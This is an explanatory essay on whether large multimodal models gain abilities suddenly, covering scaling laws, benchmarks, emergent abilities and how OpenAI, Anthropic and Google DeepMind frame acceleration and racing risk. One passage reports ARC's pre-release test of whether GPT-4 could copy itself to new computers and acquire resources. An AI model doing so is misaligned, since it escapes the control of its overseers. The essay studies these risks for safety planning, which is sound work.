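# Capability acceleration: whether large multimodal models gain abilities suddenly, and whether competition leaves time for caution

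## Large multimodal models and how their progress is measured

A large multimodal model is a large neural network that takes in, and sometimes produces, more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound and video. The chatbots and software agents of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic run on such models. Since 2023, developers have warned that these models may gain abilities too quickly or too abruptly for safety work to keep up. Capability acceleration is a convenient name for this concern, though not a fixed technical term. Whether the concern is well founded depends partly on how one measures ability, and the common measures show different patterns of progress.

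### From GPT-4 to Gemini 4

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is an early example. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model accepts text and images mixed in any order and replies in text. Given pictures of a smartphone with a bulky old monitor plug in its charging port, it described them panel by panel and explained why the combination was funny. OpenAI also compared GPT-4 with a version without vision, and the two scored the same on many exams. The version with vision scored six points higher out of 170 on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for admission to American graduate schools, and slightly lower on a chemistry contest. Most of these exams are largely text, so the comparison is a weak test of what the model could do with pictures.

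Google's current models accept many more kinds of input. Google calls Gemini 4 Carbon its most powerful model in *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026). Every Gemini 4 model can receive PDFs, slide decks, spreadsheets, audio and video directly, according to Google's *Introducing file slicing controls in the Gemini API*, and a developer can send a few minutes of a recording and choose whether the model gets the transcript, the frames or the sound. Smaller models can have this range too. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) quotes Meta as claiming "native understanding of text, images, audio and video" for Muse Ember, the smallest model it offers.

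Multimodal models vary more in their outputs than in their inputs. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which covers a predecessor of Gemini 4, lists text, images, audio and video as inputs and only text as output. Gemini Omni Flash accepts the same four kinds of input but produces video with sound, according to Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*. Both models count as multimodal, but a test that suits one would be useless for the other.

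### How developers make a model

A neural network computes an output by combining an input with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have many billions of them. Training means using examples, called training data, to find good values for the parameters. Developers first split the data into tokens. A text token is a word or part of a word, while images and sound need their own encodings.

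In pre-training, the first stage, the network receives a stretch of data and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly, in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. It repeats this across an enormous body of data. OpenAI pre-trained GPT-4 this way on publicly available data and data it had licensed. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists web documents, code, images, audio and video as pre-training data for that later model.

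Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training a model takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per training token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, in which case only that fraction is counted. Because compute grows with both model size and the amount of data, researchers often use it as a single measure of scale. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute, model size and dataset composition, citing competition and safety. Its charts set GPT-4's compute at 1 and show smaller models as fractions of it, so readers can see that one run used a thousandth of the compute of another but can't tell how much either used.

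After pre-training, a model can continue text, but the continuation may not answer a user's question. Post-training, the second stage, turns the model into something people can use. OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Google's post-training data for Gemini 3 Pro also included human preferences, along with instruction-tuning data (typically requests paired with suitable replies) and other data for reinforcement learning.

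Post-training appears to have added little to GPT-4's abilities. On the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tested, the model did equally well on average before and after RLHF. That result covers only one model and one form of question, and it does not necessarily apply to later systems, some of which went through long reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Inference compute is the compute a finished model uses to answer. It is roughly two operations per parameter per token, or 200 billion operations per token for the model in the example above. If that model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, it uses about forty times as much compute as it would for the answer alone. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, did steadily better on mathematics and programming with more compute per answer. A developer can thus raise a model's scores without changing its parameters,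 and a chart that plots scores against training compute alone will not show where the gain came from.

### Loss, perplexity and the scaling law

The measure closest to what pre-training does is the loss, which records how badly a model predicts data. To compute it, one takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually occurred, takes the natural logarithm, reverses the sign, and averages over all N tokens:

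L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. If a model gave the three correct tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative natural logarithms would be 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss would be their average, 1.39.

Perplexity expresses the loss on another scale, so it adds no information. It equals e^L, where L is the loss and e is the base of natural logarithms. In the example, a loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of about 4, which means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens.

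Researchers compute loss on held-out data, which is data not used in training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising. For GPT-4, OpenAI used its internal codebase, and it chose loss because loss tends to be less noisy than other measures across different amounts of compute. This is partly because loss is averaged over all the tokens in a large body of code, so a few lucky or unlucky guesses hardly change it. However, loss on computer code does not show how well a model handles photographs.

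As training compute rises, loss falls in a regular way, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that regularity. OpenAI used this one:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants that researchers estimate from a series of trained models. The exponent b is negative, so aC^b shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, because the data are not fully predictable. Several words could follow "she opened the", for example, and even a perfect model could only assign each its correct probability.

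The size of b determines how fast the reducible part, aC^b, falls. If b = −0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, whatever the starting point. The table shows an invented model with a reducible part of 1.00 and a floor c of 1.70.

| Training compute | Reducible part | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.70 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 2.59 | 13.3 |
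| 100 | 0.79 | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 2.41 | 11.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 2.20 | 9.0 |

Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and brings a slightly smaller gain. Halving the reducible part of the loss takes about a millionfold increase in compute. If one subtracts c from the loss and plots the remainder against compute on logarithmic axes, the points fall on a straight line of slope b. This makes the formula useful for planning, because a developer can train a few small models, draw the line through their results and extend it, as OpenAI did to forecast GPT-4's final loss.

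Calling these relationships "laws" somewhat overstates how general they are. The constants hold for models trained by the same method on similar data. A better method or cleaner data gives a different curve, with lower loss for the same compute. Progress from one year to the next can therefore come from more compute or from better methods and data.

### Benchmarks and metrics

A model's loss does not directly show whether it can write a program or pass an exam. To test such abilities, researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that they can give to different models. A metric is the rule that turns the answers into a number. The table gives some of the results that OpenAI published for GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

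| Benchmark | Tasks | Metric | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Share correct | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | Short programs in the language Python | Share that pass the tests | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| DROP | Reading comprehension and arithmetic | F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers | 64.1 | 80.9 |
| Uniform Bar Exam (simulated) | Licensing exam for American lawyers | Points out of 400 | 213 | 298 |
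| The same exam | The same answers | Percentile among human candidates | about 10th | about 90th |

The last two rows come from the same exam papers. GPT-4 scored two-fifths more points than GPT-3.5, which moved it from near the bottom of the human candidates to near the top, because most of them score between GPT-3.5's 213 and GPT-4's 298. Both figures are correct, but the change looks more dramatic if a reader sees only the percentiles.

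Scores also depend on how the tester presents the task. OpenAI gave GPT-4 five solved examples before each MMLU question but none before the HumanEval problems. For GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it had the model write out its reasoning before answering. Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, also affects scores. OpenAI found that parts of the large benchmark BIG-bench had accidentally been included in GPT-4's training set, and it dropped the benchmark from its results. For the exams, it scored the model with and without the questions that appeared in its training data and reported the lower score. OpenAI also deliberately included part of GSM-8K's training set in GPT-4's pre-training data, which makes GPT-4's 92% on that benchmark hard to compare with the scores of models that weren't trained on that data.

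Even a perfectly clean task score would measure something different from loss. Loss gives every token the same weight, and much of any text is spelling, grammar and stock phrases, whereas a task score depends on the few tokens that carry the answer. For example, a page of 1,000 tokens might end with the solution to a sum, which is a single token. If the model's probability for that token rises from 1% to 90% and nothing else changes, that token's loss falls from 4.61 to 0.11. Averaged over the page, this lowers the loss by 0.0045, about a twenty-fourth of the drop from the first tenfold rise in compute in the invented model above. The model has gone from almost never solving the sum to nearly always solving it, but its loss has barely changed. A model may also lower its loss by getting better at punctuation, without improving its task score.

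Scoring rules also differ in how they respond to small improvements. Loss falls with any rise in the probability of the right token, but when a model has to pick one letter in a multiple-choice question, its score changes only if its pick changes.

A smooth loss curve does not guarantee smooth progress on any particular task. OpenAI's results on LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises, are a small example. GPT-3.5 could already program to some extent, solving 12 of 41 easy problems, and GPT-4 solved 31. Of 45 hard problems, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4 solved three. Taken alone, the hard problems might suggest that GPT-4 had gained a new ability, but three solved problems are too few to be strong evidence. OpenAI has kept the compute of both models secret, so nobody outside the company can work out how much scale increased between them.

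Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not be forecast from the smaller models. They have reported many such abilities in models whose loss was falling as smoothly as the formula predicts. It is puzzling that single abilities can seem to appear suddenly while loss declines only a little with each increase in compute.

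## What developers mean by capability acceleration

Concerns about acceleration include abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. Developers have also used the word for rivals that hurry one another and for AI that speeds up AI research. Each of these can happen without the others, so evidence for one may not support the others.

### Acceleration risk in the GPT-4 system card

Along with GPT-4, OpenAI published a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's dangers and its own efforts to reduce them. In a section of about half a page, OpenAI worried that "racing dynamics", in which developers hurry because their rivals do, would have three effects. They would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring "accelerated AI timelines", meaning that powerful systems would arrive sooner. OpenAI called these effects together "acceleration risk". Only the third concerns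 the speed of progress, since a race could lower safety standards without making any new ability arrive sooner.

For background, OpenAI cited a mathematical model of AI races that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2013. It also quoted its own 2018 Charter, a statement of principles on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

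This promise covers the end of a race but gives little guidance for the years before, when no project is close to AGI and each launch may prompt other projects to speed up. GPT-4 was such a launch, and OpenAI tried to find out beforehand how much it would intensify the race.

OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to the GPT-4 launch, such as its timing, its publicity and the way the model was sold, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. They predicted that waiting a further six months would reduce acceleration, and so would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received. OpenAI did not say how many forecasters took part, which indicators they used or how large a reduction they expected, so a reader can't tell whether a six-month delay would have slowed rivals by six months or by a week. Such forecasts are also hard to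 check, because each compares two possible launches and only one takes place. OpenAI described the method as experimental.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 without the further delay. It had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, and it gave acceleration risk as one reason for spending that time. An early copy of the card put the period at eight months. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI dates its preparations from early August, a little over seven months before the launch, so the difference may only reflect what it counted as safety work.

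More seriously, critics soon noticed that OpenAI had given no reason for rejecting the longer delay. It had doubted that quiet publicity would help much because recent launches had shown that this has a limited effect when the public can easily try a new ability. It also didn't say how much of the first six months it would have needed anyway for testing and training unrelated to rivals. In the card, OpenAI calls the launch a balance between reducing risk, allowing good uses and learning from deployment, but that would justify a launch in September as well as one in March.

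The criticism doesn't show that OpenAI chose wrongly. The forecasters estimated how a delay would affect acceleration, not whether it would be worthwhile overall. OpenAI may have thought that a second six months would achieve less than the first, or that a less careful rival would launch in the meantime. But it published the forecast it had asked for without explaining how it had weighed that forecast in its decision.

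In a separate evaluation of GPT-4's effect on international stability, OpenAI concluded that the model would most likely affect other countries by raising demand there for competing products. This fits OpenAI's doubts about quiet publicity, since a modest announcement will do little to reduce demand that comes from using GPT-4 or seeing others use it. OpenAI also listed conditions that can speed up development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, and know-how that scientists pass on in person. The list also includes existing export control agreements, which is surprising because their usual purpose is to keep technology from rivals. OpenAI did not explain this, but one possible reason is that a country that can't buy a technology has more cause to build its own.

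### Gains in a model that has not changed

At the end of the card, OpenAI separately advises other developers to plan for "capability jumps" in the same base model, the network produced by pre-training. This advice applies even if developers are not racing and the model does not get larger. Fine-tuning (further training on selected data) could cause such a jump, as could chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user has the model write out its reasoning. OpenAI wants developers to account for these jumps in their safety tests and, above a critical level of danger, to require positive assurance that a system is safe.

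Researchers call this elicitation, which means getting more ability out of a trained model through prompting, fine-tuning, tools or surrounding software. A negative test result is hard to interpret because better elicitation might have changed it. Before the launch, for example, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources. ARC placed the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The model was ineffective at the task. However, ARC tested early versions and could not fine-tune them. The version that OpenAI released could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require ARC to fine-tune and test the final version.

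Tools can have a similar effect. One tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a chemical database, and programs that propose changes to a molecule and check whether a supplier sells the new version. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found alternative compounds that were available to buy. The base model had not changed, but testing it alone would have missed what it could do with these tools.

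In the card's discussion of the economy, OpenAI adds a third idea, that AI may plausibly speed up technological development in general and the development of better AI in particular. It refers readers to the section on acceleration, but that section deals only with races and their causes. OpenAI thus used "acceleration" for two processes. People in a race work faster because of their rivals, while AI that improves AI could speed up progress even with a single developer.

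### Anthropic's reluctance to advance the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) appeared six days before GPT-4 and linked several of the same ideas. Anthropic expected rapid progress because the compute used for the largest models was growing quickly and more compute reliably improved performance. It feared that this progress might set off races in which companies or countries deploy systems they have no good reason to trust. It also thought that using AI in AI research could make the change "especially swift", citing programming models that already made researchers more productive.

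Anthropic described overall performance as rising smoothly and predictably with compute, but said large models differ in kind from small ones, with "sudden, unpredictable changes" along the way. These claims are compatible because a smooth average can hide sudden changes in individual abilities. Smooth average progress helps a developer plan its next model, but because of sudden changes, the developer can't learn everything it needs to know from smaller, safer ones.

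Anthropic used the second point to justify building large models. It argued that some dangers might appear only in systems near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models, so a safety laboratory without such models would study the wrong thing. The company admitted that its safety research could speed up the technology it was meant to make safe. It tried to keep pace with the field without speeding it up, so it generally did not publish research on improving capabilities. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research and began to deploy it only when the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

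When Anthropic shared the essay on an online forum, readers disagreed about how much this restraint had achieved. One credited the company with not releasing Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, even though an earlier release would have brought it attention and investment. Another feared that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that talked most about safety, were speeding up progress by racing each other. A third suspected that word of Claude had reached OpenAI and encouraged it to build ChatGPT, though he put the chance at only about 30% and offered no proof. Still, his suggestion points to a real weakness in holding a model back, because rivals can learn a lot just from knowing that something works. Another participant ranked a developer's options by how much they speed up the field. From least to most, they were building nothing, building in complete secrecy, building something that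 competitors hear about, giving public demonstrations, and selling the product.

Another reader used Anthropic's argument for large models to argue against scaling. If nobody knows when or why an ability will emerge, the next model may have a dangerous one, so a cautious developer would stop scaling and find out exactly which abilities emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and whether anyone could have predicted them. This objection is strongest if abilities appear abruptly. If they grow gradually, building a somewhat larger model is less risky, and Anthropic's plan to learn from each one makes more sense.

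A later dispute concerns whether Anthropic kept to its policy. In March 2024, it released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the best models then available. Critics accused the company of breaking its word. They reported that conversations with Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had left two early investors believing that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities and would release a model only after a competitor had released an equally capable one. Some employees have replied that this was the strategy at the time but never an explicit commitment.

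In the 2023 essay, Anthropic said that it did not want to raise the rate of progress and that it intended to be careful about demonstrating new abilities, but it did not promise to stay behind competitors. What Amodei said in private is known only from people's recollections. But Anthropic justified the first release of Claude by saying that others had nearly caught up. It cannot give that reason for releasing a model that is ahead of everyone else's, so its practice has changed, whether or not anyone broke a promise.

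### Jumps, speed-ups and surprises

Developers use the word "jump" loosely. Anthropic, for example, wrote of the "capability jump" from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which it attributed mostly to a 250-fold increase in compute. It expected compute for the largest models to rise about 1,000-fold over the following five years and bring an even larger jump. Smooth improvement with compute would produce gains this large from such large increases. OpenAI's jumps in an unchanged base model, by contrast, require no additional pre-training.

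To keep such cases apart, it helps to define three terms.

- A jump is a large gain in ability from a small increase in inputs such as compute, data or research effort.
- A speed-up is a rise in the rate of progress per month or year.
- A surprise is a gain that the forecasts made beforehand did not predict, whether or not it was abrupt.

A little calculus shows how the first two differ. Let A be ability, t time, and x the size of the inputs, counted in tenfold increases. Then:

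dA/dt = (dA/dx) × (dx/dt)

The rate of progress over time (dA/dt) equals the ability gained per tenfold increase in inputs (dA/dx) multiplied by the number of tenfold increases per year (dx/dt). In a jump, dA/dx is very high over a narrow range of x. A speed-up is any rise in dA/dt, and it can come from either factor. Surprise is not part of the equation because it depends on what each forecaster expected.

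Suppose a model gains ten points on a benchmark with every tenfold increase in compute. At first, the compute of the largest models doubles every two years, roughly the rate at which the number of transistors on a chip has grown under Moore's law. The best score then rises by about 1.5 points a year. Developers then spend more and raise compute tenfold each year, the rate Anthropic reported for the largest models, and the score rises by ten points a year. Progress is more than six times faster, but there is no jump, because each point still takes the same proportional increase in compute. If compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the score keeps rising by ten points a year without accelerating further.

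Whether progress counts as a speed-up can also depend on the scale. If the longest task that a model can complete grows from one hour to two, four and eight hours in successive years, the gain in hours rises every year, but the rate of doubling stays at once a year. Both descriptions are accurate, so anyone who claims a speed-up needs to say which scale they are using.

The second case is a narrow skill that appears suddenly. For example, a model might get no three-digit sums right, while one with 10% more training compute gets 80% of them right. If a broad test weights 100 skills equally and the other 99 don't change, the average score rises by only 0.8 points, so the general rate of progress hardly changes. The jump will probably surprise people, though a researcher who had seen addition appear at the same size in a similar family of models could have forecast it.

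In the third case, a steady trend with no jump or speed-up still surprises people because nobody has plotted it. Something like this happened with compute. According to Anthropic, some of its future founders and employees noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently better, and a graph of the compute behind them showed the tenfold yearly growth. Someone who assumed that compute grew at the pace of Moore's law would have expected it to rise less than threefold in three years, when it was rising 1,000-fold. On the invented benchmark, that person would have expected a gain of four to five points and seen a gain of 30.

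| Case | Jump | Speed-up | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth returns while compute begins to grow faster | No | Yes | Only for people who did not expect the extra compute |
| A narrow skill that switches on | Yes | Hardly any in general ability | Probably, but not necessarily |
| A steady trend that nobody plotted | No | No | Yes |

### Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind present a safety strategy that depends on the difference between jumps in capability and faster progress. They consider it plausible that progress will accelerate sharply, because AI that automates research could produce more and better AI, which would do still more research. Developers might then have very little time to notice a problem and react. But the strategy also assumes approximate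 continuity, meaning that general capability has no large jumps relative to compute, data and research effort. Shah and colleagues do not assume this about progress relative to calendar time.

They need continuity because it lets them test safety methods as they go. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, a developer can find where a method begins to fail and fix it before the failure becomes dangerous. It can also prepare for the abilities that the next few increases in scale might bring and leave more distant ones for later. Shah and colleagues think that if models went straight from today's chatbots to systems that could replace all human labour, developers would very likely overlook a major problem.

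The assumption allows for some jumps, provided that they meet three conditions.

**Jumps in ability should not be too large**, meaning that a model should not go from complete inability to reliable performance in one step. Shah and colleagues are less worried about moderate jumps because the severe harms they consider depend on complex plans, which require reliability. For example, if a model completes each step of a 20-step plan with a probability of 50%, independently of the others, it completes the whole plan about once in a million attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% about 82% of the time. However, this also means that an improvement from 90% to 99%, which looks small on a test of single steps, makes the plan nearly seven times as likely to succeed.

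**Surprises must not be too frequent.** A developer can respond to an occasional surprise with an emergency effort, but such efforts are too expensive to run a whole safety programme that way. The less predictable progress becomes, the wider the safety margins have to be, until no one can afford adequate protection.

A jump should affect a narrow ability and leave most others unchanged. Real tasks usually require several abilities, so the ones that have not improved will limit what the model can do. For instance, a model that suddenly became excellent at finding software flaws might still be unable to carry out a long attack. This protection weakens as the other abilities improve, because a jump in the last missing ability could then let the model do the whole task.

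Shah and colleagues first support continuity with the history of technology. When many people work to improve something, they divide the work into smaller problems. If the solutions depend on one another, a breakthrough on one problem leaves the others as bottlenecks, and if they can replace one another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, which tend to even out. The average of 100 independent contributions of equal size and variability fluctuates only a tenth as much as each one. Researchers also tend to make the easy improvements first, so later breakthroughs are harder to find. People who searched the history of technology for exceptions found several events that equalled more than a century of earlier progress on some measure. They concluded that such events are nevertheless rare, and that the arguments for treating AI as a special case are weak.

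The averaging argument depends on contributions being at least partly independent. A general method, such as a better way to pre-train, can improve a model's results in programming, mathematics and translation at the same time, and those gains would not average out. Shah and colleagues accept that a radically different training technique could bring a discontinuous improvement, but think it unlikely. They say they would have to rethink their whole strategy if the way developers build AI changed completely.

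Shah and colleagues also consider whether a model might reach a level of coherent reasoning that makes many new abilities possible at once. Chain-of-thought prompting has a threshold of sorts, since it helps only once models reach a certain size, but average performance with it across many tasks improves smoothly as models grow. They infer that future thresholds will probably matter little. This is a reasonable default, but one prompting method is limited evidence for predicting the behavior of much more capable systems.

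They know of few dramatic jumps even on single tasks. They searched published research for tasks on which a model had gone from guessing to more than 90% correct, and found only a handful. GPT-3 did it on MAWPS, a set of mathematical word problems. GPT-4 did it on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest for problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Both gains came with about ten times more training compute or greater, though the figure for GPT-4 is an outside estimate. It is unclear whether either gain was a jump by the definition above, because a tenfold increase is not small and a model of intermediate size might have scored somewhere in between.

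Elicitation is harder to fit into this scheme. Most studies of scale change only the size of the model, so they can miss gains from new prompts, tools or post-training. Shah and colleagues are most concerned that somebody outside the laboratory will discover a technique that works on models already in public use. Many users could then gain an ability that no safety test had covered. OpenAI's 2023 warning was similar. A developer can't control what outsiders discover about a model it has already released, even if it delays the next one.

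Continuity is also less reassuring than it may seem, because research effort counts as an input. Suppose AI systems take over most AI research and produce several years of progress in a few months. Shah and colleagues agree that this could look like a large jump on a calendar, but progress would still be continuous by their definition, because research effort would have risen just as steeply. They add that AI could also help with safety work, so the labour spent on preparing for new abilities would grow too. The plan works only if enough of that labour goes to safety and people can trust the results, and continuity doesn't guarantee either condition.

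### The concern as an argument

One can combine these worries into an argument with four premises:

1. Abilities can jump.
2. Abilities are hard to predict.
3. Progress is speeding up.
4. Competition cuts the time available for caution.

The conclusion is that dangerous abilities may come into use before adequate safeguards are ready. None of the three developers presents the argument in this form, and they do not give the premises equal weight.

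| Premise | OpenAI | Anthropic | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | Possible in an unchanged base model | Large models undergo sudden changes | Narrow ones occur; large general ones are unlikely |
| Hard to predict | True of some abilities | Overall gains are predictable; particular behaviour is not | General ability is fairly predictable from inputs |
| Speeding up | Plausible, as AI helps to develop AI | Possible, through AI used in research | Plausible, through automated research |
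| Competition | The core of "acceleration risk" | Could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems | Could make one developer's restraint ineffective |

The four premises look like links in a chain, which would mean that refuting any one of them refutes the conclusion. In fact, they are closer to separate ways of running out of time. Let W be the warning time, from the moment a developer has good reason to expect a dangerous ability until a model has it. Let D be the delay for which the developer then holds the model back, and S the time it takes to build and test safeguards, counted from the warning. The safeguards come too late if:

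W + D < S

Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at 70 points on some test, and developers start preparing safeguards, which take 18 months, when a model reaches 50. If scores rise by ten points a year, the warning time is 24 months, and the safeguards are ready six months early. If scores rise by 20 points a year, the warning time is 12 months, and the developer has to hold the model back for six months until the safeguards are ready, which it may refuse to do under strong competition. Progress in this example is smooth and predictable, so the first two premises are false, but the conclusion still holds.

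The third premise is also stronger than the argument needs. The argument depends on how fast progress is compared with safety work, so progress of 20 points a year leaves too little time even if the rate has been the same for a decade. An unexpected jump can also leave too little time when progress is generally slow, because it can eliminate the warning time. The developer would then have to wait the full 18 months.

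Jumps do most of their harm when nobody expects them. A jump that forecasters predict two years ahead leaves enough time for 18 months of preparation. Even a gradual gain shortens the warning time if nobody predicted it and nobody is measuring that ability. The second premise therefore matters more to this argument than the first, although jumps are one of the main reasons prediction might fail.

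Competition is the hardest premise to do without, because a developer with no rivals could delay release for as long as the safeguards required, however short the warning. But a developer that has not noticed an ability has no reason to wait, and users may discover it after release. Some harms could also occur before release, during training or internal use. And a company without competitors may still hurry, for example because it needs revenue.

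Shah and colleagues hope that AI will also shorten the time that safeguards take. If faster AI research cut the warning time in the example from 12 months to six and the work on safeguards from 18 months to nine, the shortfall would fall from six months to three. But some parts of safety work may be hard to speed up, such as watching how people use a system or agreeing on common standards with other companies. If safeguards still took 14 months, the shortfall would grow to eight.

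No single finding about sudden jumps in ability can therefore show whether the concern is justified. If abilities never appeared abruptly, developers could rely more on tests of smaller models, and one common reason for short warnings would disappear. But fast progress, even if fully predictable, could still leave developers too little time for caution if competition kept them from waiting.

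## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Most of the evidence for sudden abilities comes from language models trained between 2020 and 2022. Researchers plotted test scores against model size and found that some curves stayed flat over a wide range and then rose steeply. In 2023, critics scored some of the same answers by different rules, and the steep rises became gradual. The two sides agree on more of the facts than their papers' titles suggest.

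### The first reports

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes large models as predictable in general but not in detail. As models grow, loss falls smoothly and average performance across many tasks tends to improve. A single skill can still appear abruptly, because any one task is a tiny part of what a model can produce. The paper compares this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season.

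They took three examples from earlier publications. The best known is arithmetic in GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. The increase came somewhere between 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, depending on the operation and the number of digits.

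The second example is MMLU, the multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, on which guessing earns 25%. Small versions of Gopher, a DeepMind model, scored below 30%, while the full version with 280 billion parameters scored 60%.

The third example concerns Google models that write short programs. When the size roughly doubled, from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters, the share of programs that solved the assigned problem rose from 6% to 13%. It had hardly risen over the previous hundredfold increase in size. This is by far the smallest increase in scale of the three examples, so it comes closest to a jump in the strict sense. But it is also the smallest gain, and the larger model still failed 87% of the time.

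None of these skills is dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues chose them as illustrations and warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way. If they did, tests on smaller models would not reveal them.

### A definition and a survey

Later that year, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Most later work uses this definition. On a graph, the score stays near the level of guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. They trained no new models for the survey and relied mainly on published results. Their eight main examples come from five model families, each a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes.

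| Family | Developer | Number of sizes | Parameters, smallest to largest | Increase in training compute from the second-largest model to the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 8 | 125 million to 175 billion | 14-fold |
| LaMDA | Google | 13 | 2.1 million to 137 billion | 5-fold |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 4 | 417 million to 280 billion | 43-fold |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 4 | 417 million to 70 billion | 66-fold |
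| PaLM | Google | 3 | 8 billion to 540 billion | 9-fold |

The eight examples use three scoring rules. Exact match gives a point only if the whole answer is right. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, compares short runs of words in the answer with those in a reference answer. Accuracy here means the share of questions on which the model picks the right option.

| Task | Scoring rule | Where the score first rises clearly above chance |
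|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction and multiplication of two- and three-digit numbers | Exact match | GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, LaMDA at 68 billion |
| Converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling | BLEU | At about the same scale |
| Unscrambling the letters of a word | Exact match | At about the same scale |
| Answering questions in Persian | Accuracy | PaLM at 62 billion |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Accuracy | Gopher at 280 billion |
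| Relating words such as "north" to positions in a grid of text | Accuracy | GPT-3 at 175 billion |
| MMLU | Accuracy | Chinchilla at 70 billion, GPT-3 at 175 billion, Gopher at 280 billion |
| Word in Context, on whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | Accuracy | PaLM at 540 billion |

Results that don't improve with model size can mislead experts, as they did on the Word in Context benchmark. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when given one solved example. OpenAI's researchers suspected the network's design or training objective, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later did better than chance with much the same design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

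Wei and colleagues also counted how often this pattern occurs. Two of them sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-bench, the large collection of tests that OpenAI dropped from its GPT-4 results. They labelled 67 as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly. On another 45, no model beat chance, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, for example because they had too few questions. The sorting depended partly on judgement, since "near chance" has no fixed boundary. A larger figure, 137, is often used to describe the phenomenon as a whole, but it comes from Wei's separate blog post, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, not from the paper.

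Nobody could have guessed from subject matter which 67 tasks would be emergent. The highest shares of emergent tasks were in analogies, ambiguous words, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Mathematics had a fairly low share, although arithmetic had supplied some of the first examples of emergence.

The scale at which an ability appears also depends on how the developer trains the model. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, even though both had used more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that changes to the network and better data, including more code and more languages, may explain the difference. Training a model to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters or more, and to make performance worse at 8 billion or fewer.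 Another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. Developers therefore can't assume that a new family of models will gain an ability at the same size as an earlier one.

### From guessing to nearly perfect

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed the literature in 2025 and found that, on most tasks with reported emergence, the gain was no more than 50 percentage points. Two exceptions are GPT-3's rise from guessing to over 90% on MAWPS word problems and GPT-4's on Hindsight Neglect.

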